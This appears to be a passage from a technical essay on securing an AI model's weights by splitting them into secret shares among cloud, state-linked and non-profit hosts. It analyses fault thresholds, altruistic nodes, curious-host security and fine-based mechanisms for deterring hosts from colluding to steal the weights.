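All these limits treat *t* as known. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers of distributed systems should give each machine its own probability of failure, with a higher one for members from an enemy state. The paper compares two Byzantine fault-tolerant systems, one with four machines and one with five, both meant to survive one fault. The larger system is at least 42 times less likely to produce inconsistent records, because more machines have to agree before it acts, but it is 1.67 times more likely to stall. Raising *k* involves a similar trade-off.

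Nobody has records of how often states order hosts to hand over model shares, unlike disk failures, which companies have tracked for years. A developer's probabilities for such orders are therefore guesses, more useful for comparing designs than for measuring how safe a single design is.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives ordinary machines one probability of being Byzantine and suspect machines a higher one. In the running example, suppose that hosts 6 to 8 are certain to be Byzantine and that an intruder has a 2% chance each year of taking over each of the other six. Suppose also that no cloud colludes and that intruders cooperate with the Byzantine hosts. At *k* = 6, the intruders and Byzantine hosts can together steal the model if intruders take over at least three of the other six hosts, and they can stop the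 service if intruders take over at least one.

These break-ins may have a common cause, such as a flaw in software that all six hosts use. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which deals with checks on AI-assisted software development, has a simple formula for this. If each of *m* checkers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is

*p*ᵐ + *ρ*(*p* − *p*ᵐ),

where *ρ* is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For three checkers that each fail 20% of the time, the chance is 0.8% at one extreme and 20% at the other. The formula amounts to assuming that all the checkers share one fate with probability *ρ* and are independent otherwise. The table applies the same assumption to the six hosts, with *ρ* either 0 or 0.1.

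| *k* | Theft, *ρ* = 0 | Theft, *ρ* = 0.1 | Stoppage, *ρ* = 0 | Stoppage, *ρ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.015% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.57% | 0.71% | 0.57% | 0.71% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.21% | 11.4% | 10.5% |

If break-ins are independent, raising *k* from 5 to 6 makes theft 37 times less likely. If they have even a small common cause, it makes theft only about three times less likely. In both cases, the chance of a stoppage rises from under 1% to over 10%. If all six hosts were always broken into together, the chance of theft would be 2% at every *k* in the table. Removing a shared supplier may therefore reduce the chance of theft more than adding one to *k*.

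Collusion makes the uncertainty about *t* much more dangerous. Suppose *k* = 6 and two clouds are already colluding, which the arrangement is supposed to withstand. Together with the Byzantine hosts they have five shares, so a break-in at any one of the other four hosts would give them the sixth. Even if break-ins are independent, the chance of that is 7.8% a year, about 500 times the chance of theft when no cloud colludes.

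The suspect hosts might also turn out to be harmless. Suppose *k* = 6 and three colluding clouds need the shares of hosts 6, 7 and 8, each of which is as likely to help as not. Hosts 6 and 7 follow the same orders, so the clouds would get all three shares one time in four, compared with one in eight if the hosts decided independently. If hosts 6 and 7 held the same share, the clouds would have only five different shares even if all three hosts helped, and could not rebuild the model.

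## What altruistic hosts add to security

At *k* = 6, the Byzantine hosts, 6 to 8, need three partners to rebuild the weights. The developer assumes that they can find them only among the five clouds, because host 9, the non-profit institute, is altruistic and would refuse. That leaves ten possible groups of three partners, compared with 20 if host 9 might join. The developer also relies on host 9's share if the Byzantine hosts withhold theirs. However, no fee or fine gives host 9 a reason to behave as the developer assumes.

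### Using altruistic nodes without depending on them

Aiyer and colleagues mention "Good Samaritans" as real examples of altruistic nodes, but they designed their backup system to work without any. In a service with no central authority, owners can replace the software on their machines, so nobody can guarantee that a particular node will follow the protocol. But a system that treats every non-Byzantine node as selfish can't use an altruistic node for anything a selfish node would refuse to do.

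Martin found a way to ask for more without depending on getting it. The designer gives each node a suggested protocol and a set of acceptable protocols, called its rational envelope. An altruistic node runs the suggested protocol, and a rational node may run any protocol in the envelope. This is a BAR equilibrium if, for every protocol *σ*′ that a rational node could run, its envelope contains a protocol *σ*″ such that

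*û*(*σ*′) ≤ *û*(*σ*″),

where *û* is the payoff the node expects in the worst case. The worst case includes having as few altruistic nodes around as the designer allows for, so a rational node doesn't count on anyone's generosity. The designer must also prove that the service keeps its guarantees whatever the rational nodes choose within their envelopes.

In the earlier share-checking example, the suggested protocol could be a weekly check, and the envelope could allow any interval up to a month. Host 9 would check every week, but the design is sound only if monthly checks would be enough.

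Martin's own example is a broadcast protocol called ATRB+. Nodes take turns sending a value, and all non-Byzantine nodes must accept the same one. To save messages, *t* + 2 nodes act as relays and the others communicate only with them, so the protocol needs at least *t* + 3 nodes. Each sender reports whether its machine is busy or idle, and the nodes use idle machines as relays first. Nobody can check these reports, so rational nodes always claim to be busy, which the envelope allows. Altruistic nodes report truthfully and do more of the work when idle. If a node skips a required message, it leaves its envelope, and the other nodes then demand messages from it that use more resources than obeying would have.

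With nine nodes and *t* = 3, there are five relays. If every node claims to be busy, each one relays five of every nine broadcasts. If one altruistic node is always idle, it relays all eight broadcasts it doesn't send itself, and the others relay 4.6 each on average, about 7.5% fewer. Martin did not measure the benefit. He assumes work burdens an idle machine a tenth as much as a busy one, and says this figure is arbitrary.

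If none of the nodes are altruistic, they share the work equally and the guarantees still hold. Martin and Alvisi (2007), in *How to Leverage Altruism*, call this degrading gracefully. A developer can use host 9 for extra checks and work in the same way. If the developer has misjudged host 9, it loses some efficiency but does not expose the weights.

### Cooperation in a last exchange

Some kinds of cooperation are impossible without altruists. Wong and Alvisi, in *It's on Me! The Benefit of Altruism in BAR Environments*, study two nodes that never expect to deal with each other again. One has something the other wants, and the other can pester it with requests, which slightly burden both. If neither can be altruistic, pestering doesn't work. A rational node sends a request only if a contribution might follow, and contributes only if more requests might follow. So the last request or contribution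 would be pointless, and by the same reasoning so would every earlier one.

A few altruists are enough to change this, because a node that may be dealing with an altruist has a reason to keep asking, and a rational node then contributes in order to stop the requests. In simulations where the network lost 5% of messages and more than half of the other nodes were Byzantine, rational nodes cooperated even with less than 10% of nodes altruistic. Altruists who gave in to every request were harmful, because rational nodes then cooperated only if an implausibly large share of nodes were altruistic, and sometimes not even then.

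This could matter when a hosting contract ends and the developer asks a cloud provider that expects no more fees to return its share. It doesn't help against collusion, where the danger is that hosts contribute their shares too readily.

### Obedient hosts that receive other hosts' shares

An altruistic host can end up with enough shares to rebuild the whole model without breaking any rule. Suppose *k* is 4 and hosts 6 to 8 send their shares to host 9, which already has its own. Host 9 did not ask for them and still follows the protocol, but anyone who can read its files can now rebuild the weights.

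The usual definitions of secure computation don't count this as a breach, because they limit only what malicious parties learn. Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, in *MPC with Friends and Foes*, proposed a stricter definition in 2020. It allows for up to *t* malicious hosts and up to *h* curious ones, which follow the protocol but study everything they receive. It compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a trusted party does the computing, and sets two conditions:

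- The malicious hosts can't learn more or do more damage than in the ideal version.
- No group of up to *h* other hosts can learn more than in the ideal version, even if the malicious hosts send them everything they know.

Telling honest hosts to delete unexpected messages isn't enough. Alon and colleagues point out that hosts may be unable to erase data reliably, and that a malicious host can hide information in messages the protocol requires it to send. An intruder might also take over the honest host later and find the information.

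Under standard cryptographic assumptions, hosts can compute every function securely in this sense if and only if

2*t* + *h* < *n*.

With nine hosts, three of them malicious, *h* can be at most 2. This matches the limit on colluding clouds for stored shares, for a similar reason. In the protocol that Alon and colleagues use, the hosts first compute shares of the answer, and reading the answer takes *n* − *t* shares. If a malicious host disrupts the computation of these shares, the others identify that host and start again without it. The malicious hosts can't block the answer, because *n* − *t* other hosts remain. The malicious and curious hosts together can't read it early, because *t* + *h* is less than *n* − *t*.

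To show that the bound can't be improved, Alon and colleagues consider three hosts, A, B and C, one of them malicious and one curious. A and C each hold a secret string, and all three should learn both strings. B starts with information that lets it recognise the strings but not work them out. At some point in the exchange of messages, one pair, say A and B, must have a better chance of working out the answer than B and C. If A is malicious, it can stop then and send B everything it has. B may then learn C's string while C gets no answer, which could not happen in the ideal version.

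An honest host may also turn malicious later. Alon and Peter (2025) proved in *Dynamic Security* that the same bound applies if up to *h* more hosts become corrupt after the computation ends. This would cover an institute whose new managers search its old files. However, hosts that run a model keep the same shares from one query to the next, so a host that becomes corrupt after one query counts towards *t* in the next.

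### Why a higher threshold is not always enough

A designer might handle curious hosts by choosing a protocol that tolerates *t* + *h* malicious ones. For stored shares, the equivalent is to raise *k*, which works as long as *k* doesn't exceed *n* − *t*. For computation, such a protocol may not exist. If three of nine hosts are malicious and two are curious, the protocol would have to tolerate five malicious hosts, and no protocol can guarantee that every computation finishes when most hosts are malicious.

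Even if a suitable protocol exists, it may not protect against curious hosts. Alon and colleagues give an example in which A, B and C each hold a bit. C should get the answer "yes" if A's and B's bits differ or if its own bit is 1. When C's bit is 1, the answer is always "yes", so C should learn nothing about the other bits. But the protocol's messages always reveal to C whether A's and B's bits differ.

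Under the usual definition, this protocol is secure even if two of the three hosts are malicious, because a malicious C could learn the same thing in the ideal version by claiming that its bit is 0. An honest C would not lie about its bit. If that bit is 1 and a malicious A reveals its own bit to C, C can work out B's bit in the protocol but not in the ideal version. A developer whose hosts compute on shares therefore needs a proof that specifically covers curious hosts.

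### Making one share compulsory

A developer that trusts one host more than the rest can require that host's share to reconstruct the secret. Alon and colleagues do this in parts of their protocol by splitting a secret into two pieces that are both needed, giving one to the chosen party and secret-sharing the other among the rest. For example, if the secret is 7 modulo 11, the developer might give host 9 a randomly chosen 4 and secret-share the remaining 3 among hosts 1 to 8.

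Suppose rebuilding the second part takes five of those eight shares. A group of six hosts can then rebuild the weights only if it includes host 9, which rules out 28 of the six-host groups that could rebuild them at *k* = 6. If host 9 is honest, the other eight hosts learn nothing about the weights even if they all collude. But losing host 9 now stops the service, whereas at *k* = 6 the service could survive the loss of any three hosts.

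Host 9 could cause such a loss by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran an election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. According to the association's explanation, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could recover the result, and the association had to hold the election again. From now on two of the three parts will be enough, according to heise online's *WTF*, so two trustees could collude.

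The trustee made an honest mistake, but a node that crashes can't count as altruistic in Martin's version of the BAR model. A developer should therefore check host 9's backups as well as its motives, though each backup of a compulsory share is another place to steal it from.

A compulsory share also gives attackers an obvious target. Someone who wants to stop the service only needs to disable host 9, and a state that already has five other shares can put all its effort into breaking into that host. A small institute may not be able to keep such an attacker out.

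If the developer keeps a full copy of the weights anyway, it may be a better holder of the compulsory part than the institute. A thief who broke into the developer's systems could already take the full copy, so keeping the compulsory part there would add little risk, and the developer could issue new shares if it lost that part. As before, though, the developer would have to take part whenever anyone used the model. It could avoid this by giving host 9 the same compulsory part, so that either could supply it, but a thief could then steal it from either.

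Trusting a host with a compulsory share is very different from trusting it with the whole model. Hegde, Koti and colleagues (2022) argue that protocols defeat the purpose of secure computation if they guarantee an answer by letting an honest party see everyone's private inputs. If host 9 could rebuild the weights whenever another host failed, the developer would again depend on a single organisation to protect them.

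### Altruistic towards whom?

A host is altruistic in the BAR model if it follows the developer's protocol, whatever its motives. Martin notes that Abraham and colleagues use the word differently, for nodes that depart from the protocol in ways they believe will benefit the system. Such a host may be Byzantine in Martin's sense. If host 9 were committed to open science and concluded that the public would be better off with the weights, it would be as willing as the staff of host 8 to publish its share. If it concluded instead that the model was dangerous, it might refuse to return its share.

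Supporting openness doesn't by itself make a host Byzantine. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all signed a July 2026 letter against a US ban on open-weight models. The developer needs to know whether a host would break its contract to advance its cause.

### Evidence that a host is altruistic

A host's charter shows which of its duties might conflict with the contract. If the charter requires the host to publish everything it holds, the developer should choose another host. A duty to protect other people's secrets is a good sign, but a weaker one if the board can easily repeal it.

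The institute's accounts show which funders could put pressure on it. If much of its money comes from one of the cloud providers, or from the state behind hosts 6 and 7, the developer should treat the institute as linked to that funder. The developer should also pay the institute's costs, because Wong and Alvisi warn that well-meaning participants may turn selfish if others blatantly take advantage of them.

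An audit can establish that the share is intact, that the institute can restore it from a backup and that no single employee can copy it, but it can't prove that nobody has already copied it.

The best evidence that an institute is altruistic is a promise it kept when it could have profited by breaking it. The developer should compare what the institute could have gained then with what it could gain now, because an institute that turned down $1 million might still accept $100 million. The developer should also check whether the people who made that decision still work there.

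### If the developer misjudges host 9

Suppose host 9 has honoured past agreements at a loss but is Byzantine, so *t* is 4. The table shows how many clouds the Byzantine hosts would need to steal the weights, and which hosts could stop the service without a cloud's help.

| Shares needed to rebuild | Clouds needed if host 9 is altruistic | Clouds needed if host 9 is Byzantine | Who can stop the service if host 9 is Byzantine |
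|---|---|---|---|
| Any six | 3 | 2 | Hosts 6–9 together |
| Any five | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| Host 9's and any five others | Theft is impossible | 2 | Host 9 alone |

At *k* = 6, the mistake lets two clouds steal the weights, so fines designed to deter groups of three may not work. Lowering *k* to 5 keeps the service available, but then a single cloud can steal them.

Making host 9's share compulsory prevents theft at least as well as *k* = 6 even if host 9 is Byzantine, and much better if host 9 is honest. It is therefore a good choice for a developer that only stores shares and has its own copy of the weights, which it can use to recover if host 9 stops the service. A developer without a copy could lose the model permanently.

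If the hosts compute on their shares, the bound 2*t* + *h* < *n* allows no curious hosts when *t* is 4. If they only store their shares, the developer would need eleven hosts and *k* = 7 to withstand two colluding clouds even if host 9 is Byzantine. Neither of the two new hosts could be Byzantine.

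## Penalties and rewards for rational hosts when some hosts are malicious

At *k* = 6, the developer depends on penalties to keep any three of the five clouds from joining hosts 6 to 8. Suppose a cloud would gain $300 million from a copy of the model. The developer has a 50% chance of catching it, and a cloud that gets caught loses $1 billion in fines and business. The cloud keeps the gain either way, since no court can be sure of finding every copy. In millions of dollars, colluding is worth

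300 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −200,

so a rational cloud refuses.

The chance of detection is the least certain of these invented figures, and collusion is profitable if it is below 30%. Hosts that pool their shares on a private machine still pass every audit, so the true figure could be far lower. At 5%, the loss would have to exceed $6 billion to deter collusion. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe the same problem for decryption keys split among several holders in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*. A large enough group of holders can sell a working key that can't be traced to them, for a "risk-free profit". Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026) continue work on tracing illicit decryption programs to the holders who built them in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*. But hosts that decrypt the weights once and then sell the weights leave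 no such program to trace.

### Paying colluders to report each other

Colluders know about the theft, so the developer could pay them to reveal it. *More is Merrier* (Gong, Henry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a guessing game. An organiser picks 0 or 1 at random and splits the answer among the players so that rebuilding it takes all their shares. The first player to guess correctly wins $2, and every other player loses $4. A wrong guess also costs $4, so a blind guess loses $1 on average. If two players pool their shares, both know the answer, but only one can be first. If they are equally fast, each again loses $1 on average, so neither wants to pool.

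*More is Merrier* uses this idea to stop database servers from working out which entry a customer looked up. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) extends it to parties that hold shares of a secret and must not rebuild it without permission. This is the developer's situation. Some of the parties are rational and the rest are malicious (Byzantine). The paper makes no assumption about how they collude, so it covers pooling shares on a private machine.

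Its first mechanism works as follows:

1. Each host leaves a deposit, and the developer pays a fee for each host into a fund.
2. For a fixed period, any host may send a judge proof that it knows something substantial about the secret.
3. The judge rewards the first host with a valid proof. It fines all the other hosts and withholds their fees.

Suppose stealing a model requires two clouds to collude, and each values the model at $300 million. The fee and the reward are $20 million each, and the fine is $1 billion. The table shows what one cloud ends up with, in millions of dollars, if they collude.

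| This cloud | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 320 | −700 |
| Reports | 340 | −180 on average |

Reporting is better in both columns, so both clouds report. The −180 applies when the clouds are equally fast, and a slower cloud does worse. A cloud that refuses to collude keeps its fee of 20, so colluding costs the slower cloud at least 200. That is the same loss as in the opening calculation, but the developer no longer has to detect anything, because the race to report gives the slower cloud at least a 50% chance of paying the fine.

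Write *V* for the value of the secret to each host, *F* for the fine, *S* for the fee and *R* for the reward. The slower of two clouds refuses if *V* + ½(*R* + *S*) − ½*F* is less than *S*, which gives the paper's condition:

½(*F* + *S* − *R*) > *V*.

With these numbers, the fine must exceed $600 million. It doesn't matter if the faster cloud would still like to collude, since it can't do so alone.

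### How many Byzantine hosts the race can withstand

Byzantine hosts may ignore the fine and never report, so the race to report works only if every group that could rebuild the secret includes at least two rational hosts. The first mechanism therefore tolerates up to *k* − 2 Byzantine hosts. With *k* = 6, the limit is four, and the running example has three.

The required fine depends on how many clouds must join. If three must join, the slowest has at most a one in three chance of winning, so a smaller fine is enough.

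| Byzantine hosts at *k* = 6 | Clouds needed for a theft | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | More than $440 million |
| 4 | 2 | More than $600 million |
| 5 | 1 | No fine is enough |

A developer that expects three Byzantine hosts should still set the fine above $600 million, in case an intruder takes over one of the clouds. At *k* = 5 the mechanism would tolerate only three Byzantine hosts, so a break-in at a fourth host would defeat it.

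With four Byzantine hosts, the mechanism would still deter theft, but those four could stop the service by withholding their shares. The developer would then have to use its own copy of the model.

With *k* − 1 Byzantine hosts, the mechanism fails. Suppose intruders control hosts 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. Host 3 supplies the sixth share, rebuilds the model and reports at once. If the intruders let it win, it ends up with $340 million. The judge then fines every other host, including the *n* − *k* hosts that did nothing wrong (here, hosts 4, 5 and 9).

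With fewer Byzantine hosts, innocent hosts avoid the fine only because no theft takes place. If three clouds misjudged the odds and colluded with hosts 6 to 8, the first report would again cost three innocent hosts $1 billion each. Few companies would sign a contract with such a clause, and a small institute could not survive the fine.

### Why a threshold cannot protect the innocent

Fining only the guilty hosts can let a colluder escape, because with a threshold the judge can't tell which hosts colluded. Suppose hosts 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 have pooled their shares with one more host, either host 3 or host 4. If hosts 3 and 4 both stay silent, the judge receives the same reports whichever of them colluded. A rule that never fines an innocent host therefore can't fine either of them, so the sixth colluder goes unfined.

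Gong and colleagues use this to prove that no rule can both deter collusion under a threshold and guarantee that innocent hosts never lose out when up to *k* − 1 hosts are Byzantine. To deter the group in the example, the rule would have to make one of the other five lose by colluding. That host would then also do better to stay silent, and the same reasoning applies to the next host, until nobody reports. The proof assumes that reports are the judge's only evidence, but bank records or intercepted messages could still show which cloud took part.

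### Groups that give away their missing members

The developer cannot identify colluders from reports alone under a threshold, which lets any *k* hosts rebuild the secret. Gong and colleagues instead let only certain groups of *k* hosts rebuild it, chosen so that any *ω* hosts appear together in at most one of those groups. They call this list of permitted groups an *ω*-trackable access structure.

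One of their examples has seven hosts, here called A to G, and seven groups of three:

ABC, ADE, AFG, BDG, BEF, CDF, CEG.

Every pair of hosts appears in exactly one group, so *ω* is 2. If only one group has colluded, and A and D prove that they know the secret, its third member must be E.

Under the simplest rule, the judge would reward the first two hosts to report and fine the third member of their group. But if several groups collude at about the same time, the judge can fine an innocent host. Suppose every host except B has colluded, and A and C report first. The only group containing both is ABC, so the judge fines B.

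The second mechanism avoids this by discouraging reports from other groups. With seven hosts, its rules are:

- The judge dismisses a single report.
- If exactly two hosts report, it rewards both and fines the third member of their group.
- If three or more report, it looks for free riders, meaning reporters that do not form a complete group with any two of the others. It fines the last free rider, or the last reporter if there are no free riders, and rewards the rest.

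For larger groups, if more than *ω* but fewer than *k* hosts report, the judge also fines the last of them.

Suppose again that all except B have colluded, and that they can report in the order A, D, E, C, F, G. If all six reported, there would be no free riders and G would pay the fine as the last reporter, so G stays silent. F is then last and stays silent for the same reason. C would be a free rider, since A, D and E form a group without it, and it also stays silent. E now pays as the last of three reporters if it reports, and as the missing member of ADE if it doesn't. E foresees this and refuses to collude with A and D.

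The second mechanism never makes innocent hosts worse off, even with *k* − 1 Byzantine hosts, but it deters collusion only when at most *k* − 1 − *ω* hosts are Byzantine. With seven hosts, that limit is zero. If A is Byzantine and colludes with D and E, D and E can both report and collect rewards while A pays the fine.

A larger example has thirteen hosts and thirteen groups of four, with each pair again in exactly one group. It withstands one Byzantine host because any group containing that host still has three rational members, and only two can win. The table compares both examples with ordinary thresholds under the first mechanism.

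| Groups that can rebuild | Byzantine hosts with which collusion is still deterred | Innocents fined with *k* − 1 Byzantine hosts | Absent hosts that can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| The 7 listed groups | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Any 4 of 13 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The 13 listed groups | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Protecting innocent hosts therefore makes theft harder to deter and the service much easier to stop. In the seven-host example, losing A, B and C stops the service, because every group contains at least one of them.

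The designer can shift the balance by changing *ω*. If *ω* is 1, the groups don't overlap at all. The second mechanism then deters collusion as well as the first and still spares the innocent, but losing one host from each group stops the service. A higher *ω* allows more groups, which makes the service harder to stop, but it also lets more colluders escape by reporting. The developer must also choose the fine to suit *ω*:

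(*ωF* + *ωS* − *R*)/(*ω* + 1) > *V*.

For *ω* = 2 and the numbers used above, that means more than $440 million.

The second mechanism doesn't work for the nine hosts in the running example. To deter collusion with three Byzantine hosts at *k* = 6, *ω* can be at most 2. But any two groups of six out of nine hosts share at least three members, so two reporters could never identify a unique group. The list could therefore contain only one group of six, and any member of that group could stop the service. With so few hosts, the developer has to choose between the first mechanism, which puts innocent hosts at risk, and evidence from outside the protocol.

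### Models released one after another

A developer that trains a new model every year may share each one among the same cloud hosts. Hosts that expect many more models have a reason not to report collusion, because a host that reports its partners loses every later chance to collude with them. This reason disappears if everyone knows which model will be the last. The hosts would report each other over that model, so they would have no future collusion to protect when the model before it is shared, and so on back to the first. Cooperation fails in the same way in rational secret sharing with a known last round.

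For an open-ended series, the 2025 paper adds a second condition, in which *δ* is again how much a host values the next round relative to the present one:

*δV*/(1 − *δ*) < ½(*R* + *S* − *F*) − *S*/(1 − *δ*).

This can't hold if the condition ½(*F* + *S* − *R*) > *V* also holds. Adding the two inequalities gives *V*/(1 − *δ*) < −*δS*/(1 − *δ*), which is impossible because the left side is positive and the right side is not. The stated result for the first mechanism therefore doesn't protect a developer in an open-ended series.

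*More is Merrier* sets a condition that can be met. If the same servers take part every time, the reward must exceed *δV*/(1 − *δ*), the value of the future thefts that a reporter gives up. With a *δ* of 0.9 and a model worth $300 million to each cloud, the reward would have to exceed $2.7 billion, and the fine would have to be at least as large. As a cheaper alternative, Gong and colleagues suggest replacing all the servers at set intervals, so that each set serves for a known period. A developer could do the same with non-renewable contracts that cover a fixed number of models.

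### Hosts that trust each other

The race works because each cloud provider fears that its partners will report first. *A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) compares *More is Merrier* and the 2025 paper with a third whistleblowing design. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) developed that design for rational parties only.

The first two designs can deter rational parties who act individually, as long as the number of malicious parties is limited. If rational parties form a coalition whose members trust and never harm one another, these designs can only limit its size, and only if the secret is exclusive, meaning that it is worth less to each holder the more parties know it. The third design can prevent collusion even when colluders sign contracts to punish traitors, but only if those punishments are limited.

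In the running example, three clouds that trust each other could join hosts 6 to 8 and agree that nobody will report. Each would keep its fee and a model worth $300 million. Raising the fine to $10 billion would not deter them, because the judge would never learn of the theft.

Partial trust is less dangerous. Suppose hosts 1 and 2 trust each other but not host 3. *More is Merrier* counts trusting servers with the malicious ones, which would make five and exceed the limit of four. This count is cautious because hosts 1 and 2 still care about fines. Even if host 1 wins the race, host 2 pays $1 billion, and together they are $400 million worse off than if they had refused. They would collude only if they were confident that host 3 would stay silent too.

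Limiting a coalition's size helps more with databases than with weights. In *More is Merrier*, a customer picks a few servers at random from many. If it picks two out of 1,000, any given pair will both receive its query only about once in 500,000 times, so a small coalition learns little. But each host of a model always holds the same share, so three clouds that trust each other always have enough shares to reconstruct the weights. If the model is worth more when fewer parties have it, the three have a reason not to admit a fourth, but they have already stolen the weights.

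A related technique, secret sharing with snitching, lets a colluder prove that another party took part in rebuilding a secret. It has the same weakness: according to an abstract from IACR (2025), it works only if there is no large coalition of parties that trust each other.

The developer should therefore look for existing trust between clouds when it estimates *c*. Companies that jointly own a subsidiary or have worked together for years are poor choices for hosts. Fierce competitors are better, although they could still build trust by first exchanging something less valuable than a model.

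### What a host would have to prove

A host that reports others for pooling their shares has to prove that it knows the secret. This proof is much better evidence of pooling when the secret is a random encryption key than when it is the weights themselves, unless the developer's own copy of the key has leaked. A host could get the weights from another source, such as a copy stolen from the developer, and then falsely report the others. A stolen copy of the unencrypted weights wouldn't reveal the key.

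Gong and colleagues deal with three kinds of false report. One is a guess, so the judge fines anyone whose report is wrong and rejects facts that are too easy to guess. With the numbers used above, a host that has a 50% chance of guessing right expects to gain $160 million and lose $500 million. Guessing a whole encryption key is practically impossible.

A host might also know something about the secret beforehand. To catch false reports based on this knowledge, the developer shares random decoys along with the real secret, in shuffled order, and the reporter has to say which of its shares it used. With one decoy, a host that knows the secret but has not colluded picks the right share only half the time, which is enough to deter a rational host. A Byzantine host might risk a 50% chance of being fined for a 50% chance of getting every other host fined, so the developer should use many decoys.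 The paper considers decoys unnecessary for a random key, but they would help if the developer's copy of the key leaked.

Finally, the developer could give one host the secret and split the reward with it. The paper prevents this by requiring that (*n* − 1)*S* exceed *R*, so that the developer pays more in fees than it could recover. With nine hosts and the numbers above, it would pay $160 million to recover $20 million. But this calculation leaves out the fines. If they went to the developer, a single false report could earn it $8 billion. The fines should go to someone with no influence over the case, and the judge should be independent of the developer.

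The judge also has to check reports without exposing the secret. In the basic version of *More is Merrier*, accused servers defend themselves by revealing what they hold, so a malicious server could learn the secret by making a false accusation and paying the fine. The paper replaces this defense with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that an accusation is false and reveal nothing else. The 2025 paper by Gong and colleagues also uses zero-knowledge proofs, and gives the accused several weeks to respond in case they are offline or under attack. It also lets the developer, which knows the secret, prove whether a report is correct.

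### Thefts that leave nothing to report

The proofs work only if a cloud that colludes learns the secret. Suppose a buyer already has the shares of hosts 6 to 8, and three clouds each sell it one more share. Only the buyer learns the secret. The clouds have no proof to give the judge, so no race takes place, and each keeps its payment without fear of the others. The buyer may be someone the developer has never heard of and can't fine.

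The developer could offer a second reward to anyone who produces another host's share. Since it keeps a fingerprint of each share, it would know whose had leaked and would not have to fine the other hosts. A host that sold its share would then risk being reported by a buyer who wanted the reward. The leaked share would not prove that the host had sold it, however, because an intruder might have taken it. Careful colluders could also avoid the risk by using secure multi-party computation to rebuild the key without showing anyone their shares. This is easy for a key of a few dozen characters, though it would be a large task for a whole model.

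A more conventional approach is to treat a report as the start of an investigation. Competition authorities often do this with cartels. The first company to confess escapes the fine, and the authority must then prove which others took part. Suppose an investigator could prove a guilty cloud's part in the theft 70% of the time. If two clouds are needed, the slower one has a 35% chance of paying $1 billion and loses about $50 million on average by colluding. With three clouds, the slowest loses about $167 million on average. These losses are smaller than under the first mechanism, but innocent hosts would pay only if the investigator made a mistake. Hosts are also more likely to sign such a contract, so it suits the running example better.

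### Deposits, time limits and the value of a model

In the mechanisms, each host posts a deposit to guarantee that it can pay its fine. At 5% interest, a $1 billion deposit would cost each host $50 million a year, more than its $20 million fee, and would cost all nine hosts $450 million. A large cloud could promise to pay instead, since a court can reach its assets, but host 9 could neither post the deposit nor back such a promise. The developer might exempt host 9 from the fine because it is relying on the institute's commitment rather than its fear of penalties. But if the developer has misjudged the institute, host 9 could collude with other hosts without risking a fine.

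The required fine also grows with the value of the model. When two clouds are needed, the fine has to be roughly twice what the model is worth to each of them, and when three are needed, about one and a half times. For a model worth $20 billion to each cloud, that is about $40 billion or $30 billion, respectively. Requiring more rational partners lowers the multiple, but never below one. Once a fine is large enough to bankrupt the company, raising it further adds no deterrence.

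Fines also stop working once the protection period ends and hosts get their deposits back, because a host can then pool its old share with others without risking a fine. *More is Merrier* treats sales of shares after a server has left as outside its scope, but suggests holding deposits until the protection period is over and asking departing servers to prove that they have erased their memory. Such a proof can't rule out a copy on another machine. The developer could instead hold deposits until the model is too old to be worth stealing, though it can't know in advance when that will be.

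The paper's scheme also withholds service fees as insurance, because a departing server may owe more in fines than it has deposited. Withholding fees suits servers that answer thousands of queries, each worth little. But a host with one share of a very valuable model might earn $20 million a year and have five years of fees withheld. That $100 million would be a third of what it could gain from a single theft.

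All these calculations assume that the developer knows the most a host could gain, including from outsiders. Gong, Kate and colleagues state this assumption in the full version of *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, where they exclude unknown and unlimited influence from third parties outside their model, such as the government.

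## Why incentives do not hold state-controlled and ideological hosts

Hosts 6 to 8 are under the kind of outside influence that Gong and colleagues exclude. The argument that fines cannot secure an arrangement with such hosts has three steps:

1. The host wants something that the designer's utility function leaves out.
2. The penalty may not reach whoever makes the decision.
3. The host changes what the commercial hosts stand to gain, by supplying shares, money or cover.

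The first two steps explain why the developer can't deter hosts 6 to 8. The last step is more serious because fines may also fail to deter the five clouds, even if the developer has judged the clouds correctly.

### Aims and penalties that miss each other

A penalty scheme for hosts is based on fees, fines and the value of a stolen model, and it leaves out a state's wish to overtake a rival or an engineer's belief that everyone should have the weights. Game theorists usually describe players who seem irrational as rational players with unusual preferences. Schmid (2007), in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, describes malicious players this way, as selfish "just with a different utility function". Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, accept this for games in general, but object that much applied work studies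 particular kinds of game, such as auctions, in which preferences cannot be arbitrarily strange. A penalty scheme for hosts is also a game of this kind.

*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* calls an attack a "Goldfinger attack" if the attacker's motive lies outside the Bitcoin economy. The attacker might be an intelligence agency that wants Bitcoin to lose value, a protest movement, or an investor who has bet on a fall in the price. Financially motivated attackers can therefore also have reasons to attack that the incentives do not account for. For example, a trader who had bet against the developer's shares could profit from a leak without ever using the model.

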